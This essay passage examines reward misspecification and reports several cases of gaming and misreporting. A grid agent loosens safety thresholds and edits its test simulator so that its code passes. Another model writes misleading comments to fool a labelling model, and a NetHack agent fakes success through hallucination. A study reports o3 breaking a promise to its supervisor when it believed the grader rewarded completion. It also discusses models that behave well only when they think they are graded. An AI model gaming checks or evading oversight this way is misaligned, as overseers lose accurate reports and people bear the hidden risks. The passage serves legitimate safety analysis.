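In one example, a coding agent maintains the software of an energy grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then changes the simulator so that the code still passes. Recorded outages fall, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises.

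The argument rests on six premises:

1. People fix the objective before the agent learns about its environment.
2. The objective judges only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them.
3. The agent knows its environment and finds the policy with the highest expected score.
4. Pursuing an arbitrary goal this well is far worse than acting in ignorance.
5. The value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of others, or about which outcomes are possible.
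6. The agent can rarely bring about any particular outcome.

The first premise no longer holds if developers revise the objective as they go, which Marklund and colleagues agree should help. They also accept that people can patch any known loophole, but argue that there are too many loopholes to list in advance.

The second premise leaves out rules about conduct. If the grid agent has no permission to edit the simulator, it can't cheat on the tests that way. Such rules are harder to write when the dangerous action is part of the job, as it would be if the agent's task included setting the thresholds. Marklund and colleagues also point out that designers want to reward outcomes because an agent can then find solutions that nobody knows how to specify.

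Current systems often fall short of the third premise, as the PPO agents in the busy offices did. Developers usually stop training early and then freeze the model's parameters, and Marklund and colleagues leave for future work the question of when frozen systems are safe. But the objection that systems fall short of this premise weakens as training improves.

The support offered for the fourth premise is a comparison of two robots. A robot with an untrained network falls over and lies there harmlessly, while a superintelligent robot with a random goal might rearrange the world to achieve it. The comparison is plausible for an agent that powerful, but an agent that can only assign cases to clerks can at worst cause very long delays.

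The last two premises are the most doubtful. People's preferences are highly structured, and a single rule against long blackouts covers a vast number of outcomes. The grid's current settings are also evidence of what its operators want. However, Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping similar outcomes barely helps if the outcomes in each group are either all possible or all impossible.

That is unlikely for a broad group. On almost any day, the agent can find some way to keep the grid running much as before, even if each detailed version of that day is very improbable. If the agent can almost always reach some acceptable group, the formula's minimum falls from the earlier 2.3 million bits to 2.3 bits. This is only a minimum, so it doesn't prove that a short objective would be safe, and an agent might satisfy such an objective by leaving the grid alone. Still, the theorem gives little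 reason for alarm where acceptable results are easy to reach. It is a concern mainly for ambitious tasks in unfamiliar conditions.

### Tests and graders in language model training

Developers of language models have no direct measure of good work, so they train models on substitutes, such as whether code passes a set of tests or how highly a reward model trained on people's ratings scores an answer. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases of unexpected behaviour in machine learning, several of which involve such substitutes.

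A team at OpenAI accidentally trained a language model too hard on a reward model for positive sentiment. The language model then continued every story with a wedding party. Paul Christiano, who worked on the project, suggested that the reward model classified weddings as positive with more confidence than other happy events.

In one experiment, a language model wrote programming puzzles to fill an archive with every combination of skills, and a second model labelled the skills each puzzle required. In a test where the archive started with only three puzzles, the first model began adding comments that described its simple programs as needing advanced skills, and the second model copied those descriptions into its labels. The archive seemed varied until the researchers looked at the code. They fixed the problem by hiding the comments from the second model.

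A third case comes from the game *NetHack*, in which an agent had to find a character called the Oracle deep in a dungeon. The agent's reward drew on a language model's judgement of what counts as progress. Its success rate of 40 per cent made it the best agent so far by the stated objective. But it was staying on the first level and eating a mould that causes hallucinations, which make monsters appear as other creatures. When a monster appeared as the Oracle, the program that checked for success recorded one. The researchers discovered the problem only by examining what the agent did.

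Dharna and colleagues chose these cases because they were surprising, so the collection does not show how common such failures are.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested more systematically whether training teaches a model to follow its grader, the automated process that scores its work. When the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that does what its developers intend, so the difference is hard to observe. The researchers therefore changed what the model believed about the grader. They trained two copies of the model on invented documents, such as articles and textbooks. One copy's documents claimed that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other copy's documents claimed the reverse.

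Each copy then promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and found that it could not finish its task without it. The researchers ran the test on an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, from a single training run that included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
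|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behaviour depended far more than the early version's on what it thought the grader wanted. It was not simply less honest, since it kept its promise more often than the early version when it believed that honesty earned reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers' shorter account, reports a similar change in a test where the model could falsify regulatory reports.

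The researchers ran 14 coding evaluations in which the grader and the user disagreed about something harmless, such as which of two ways to write a loop. Across several stages of the run, the model became more likely on average to side with the grader, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. Its preference changed much less when the conflict was between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, so it is unlikely that later versions had merely become more obedient to everyone.

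These results come from one training run and from beliefs the researchers planted. The documents also made both copies of the early version break the promise less often than before, perhaps because so much text about honesty made honesty more prominent. Comparing the two copies accounts for much of this effect, but the individual percentages do not predict how often o3 would break a promise in ordinary use.

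### A fuller objective or continued revision

One response is to state the objective more fully, which works well when people know what is missing and can measure it. Islam and Li's agent, for example, did better with a term for unequal queues. Direct search and related methods can handle many objectives that ordinary rewards cannot, so a complicated formula is not in itself an obstacle.

A designer may not need a formula for each concern, because people can often agree on a limit more easily than on a weight. An office could minimise the mean cycle time while requiring every case to finish within 22 hours. In the clerk's example, this would raise the mean from 2.02 to 2.82 hours and cut the longest cycle time by 80 hours. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, such a limit raises the lowest value an omitted attribute can take, so the agent can sacrifice less of it.

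People can't add a term or a limit to a reward function for something they haven't thought of. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares designing a reward to writing a contract, since both require people to translate their goals into a structure that another agent will act on. Contracts are rarely complete because their writers make mistakes, can't enforce every term and have limited time for drafting.

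The alternative is to optimise less hard and keep revising the objective. Pan and colleagues' finding that more capable agents often did worse on the true reward supports optimising less hard, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proofs support revising the objective. But optimising less hard gives up some of the benefit, and revision works only if people notice the harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that people see the true state of the world at every revision. A model that behaves well whenever its inputs suggest it is being graded would break that assumption. Højmark and colleagues warn that training such a model to stop misbehaving may only teach it more about what graders check.

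People who revise an objective therefore need evidence that does not come from the grader and that the agent cannot alter. This evidence is easy to get in an office, because the person whose case has waited 102 hours will complain, and reporting the longest wait alongside the mean would reveal the problem sooner. A fuller objective can probably cover most of what matters there. But an agent that runs a grid or writes software can affect far more than anyone routinely checks, so its designers will have to rely more on revision and limit how much the agent can change before someone has looked at the results.
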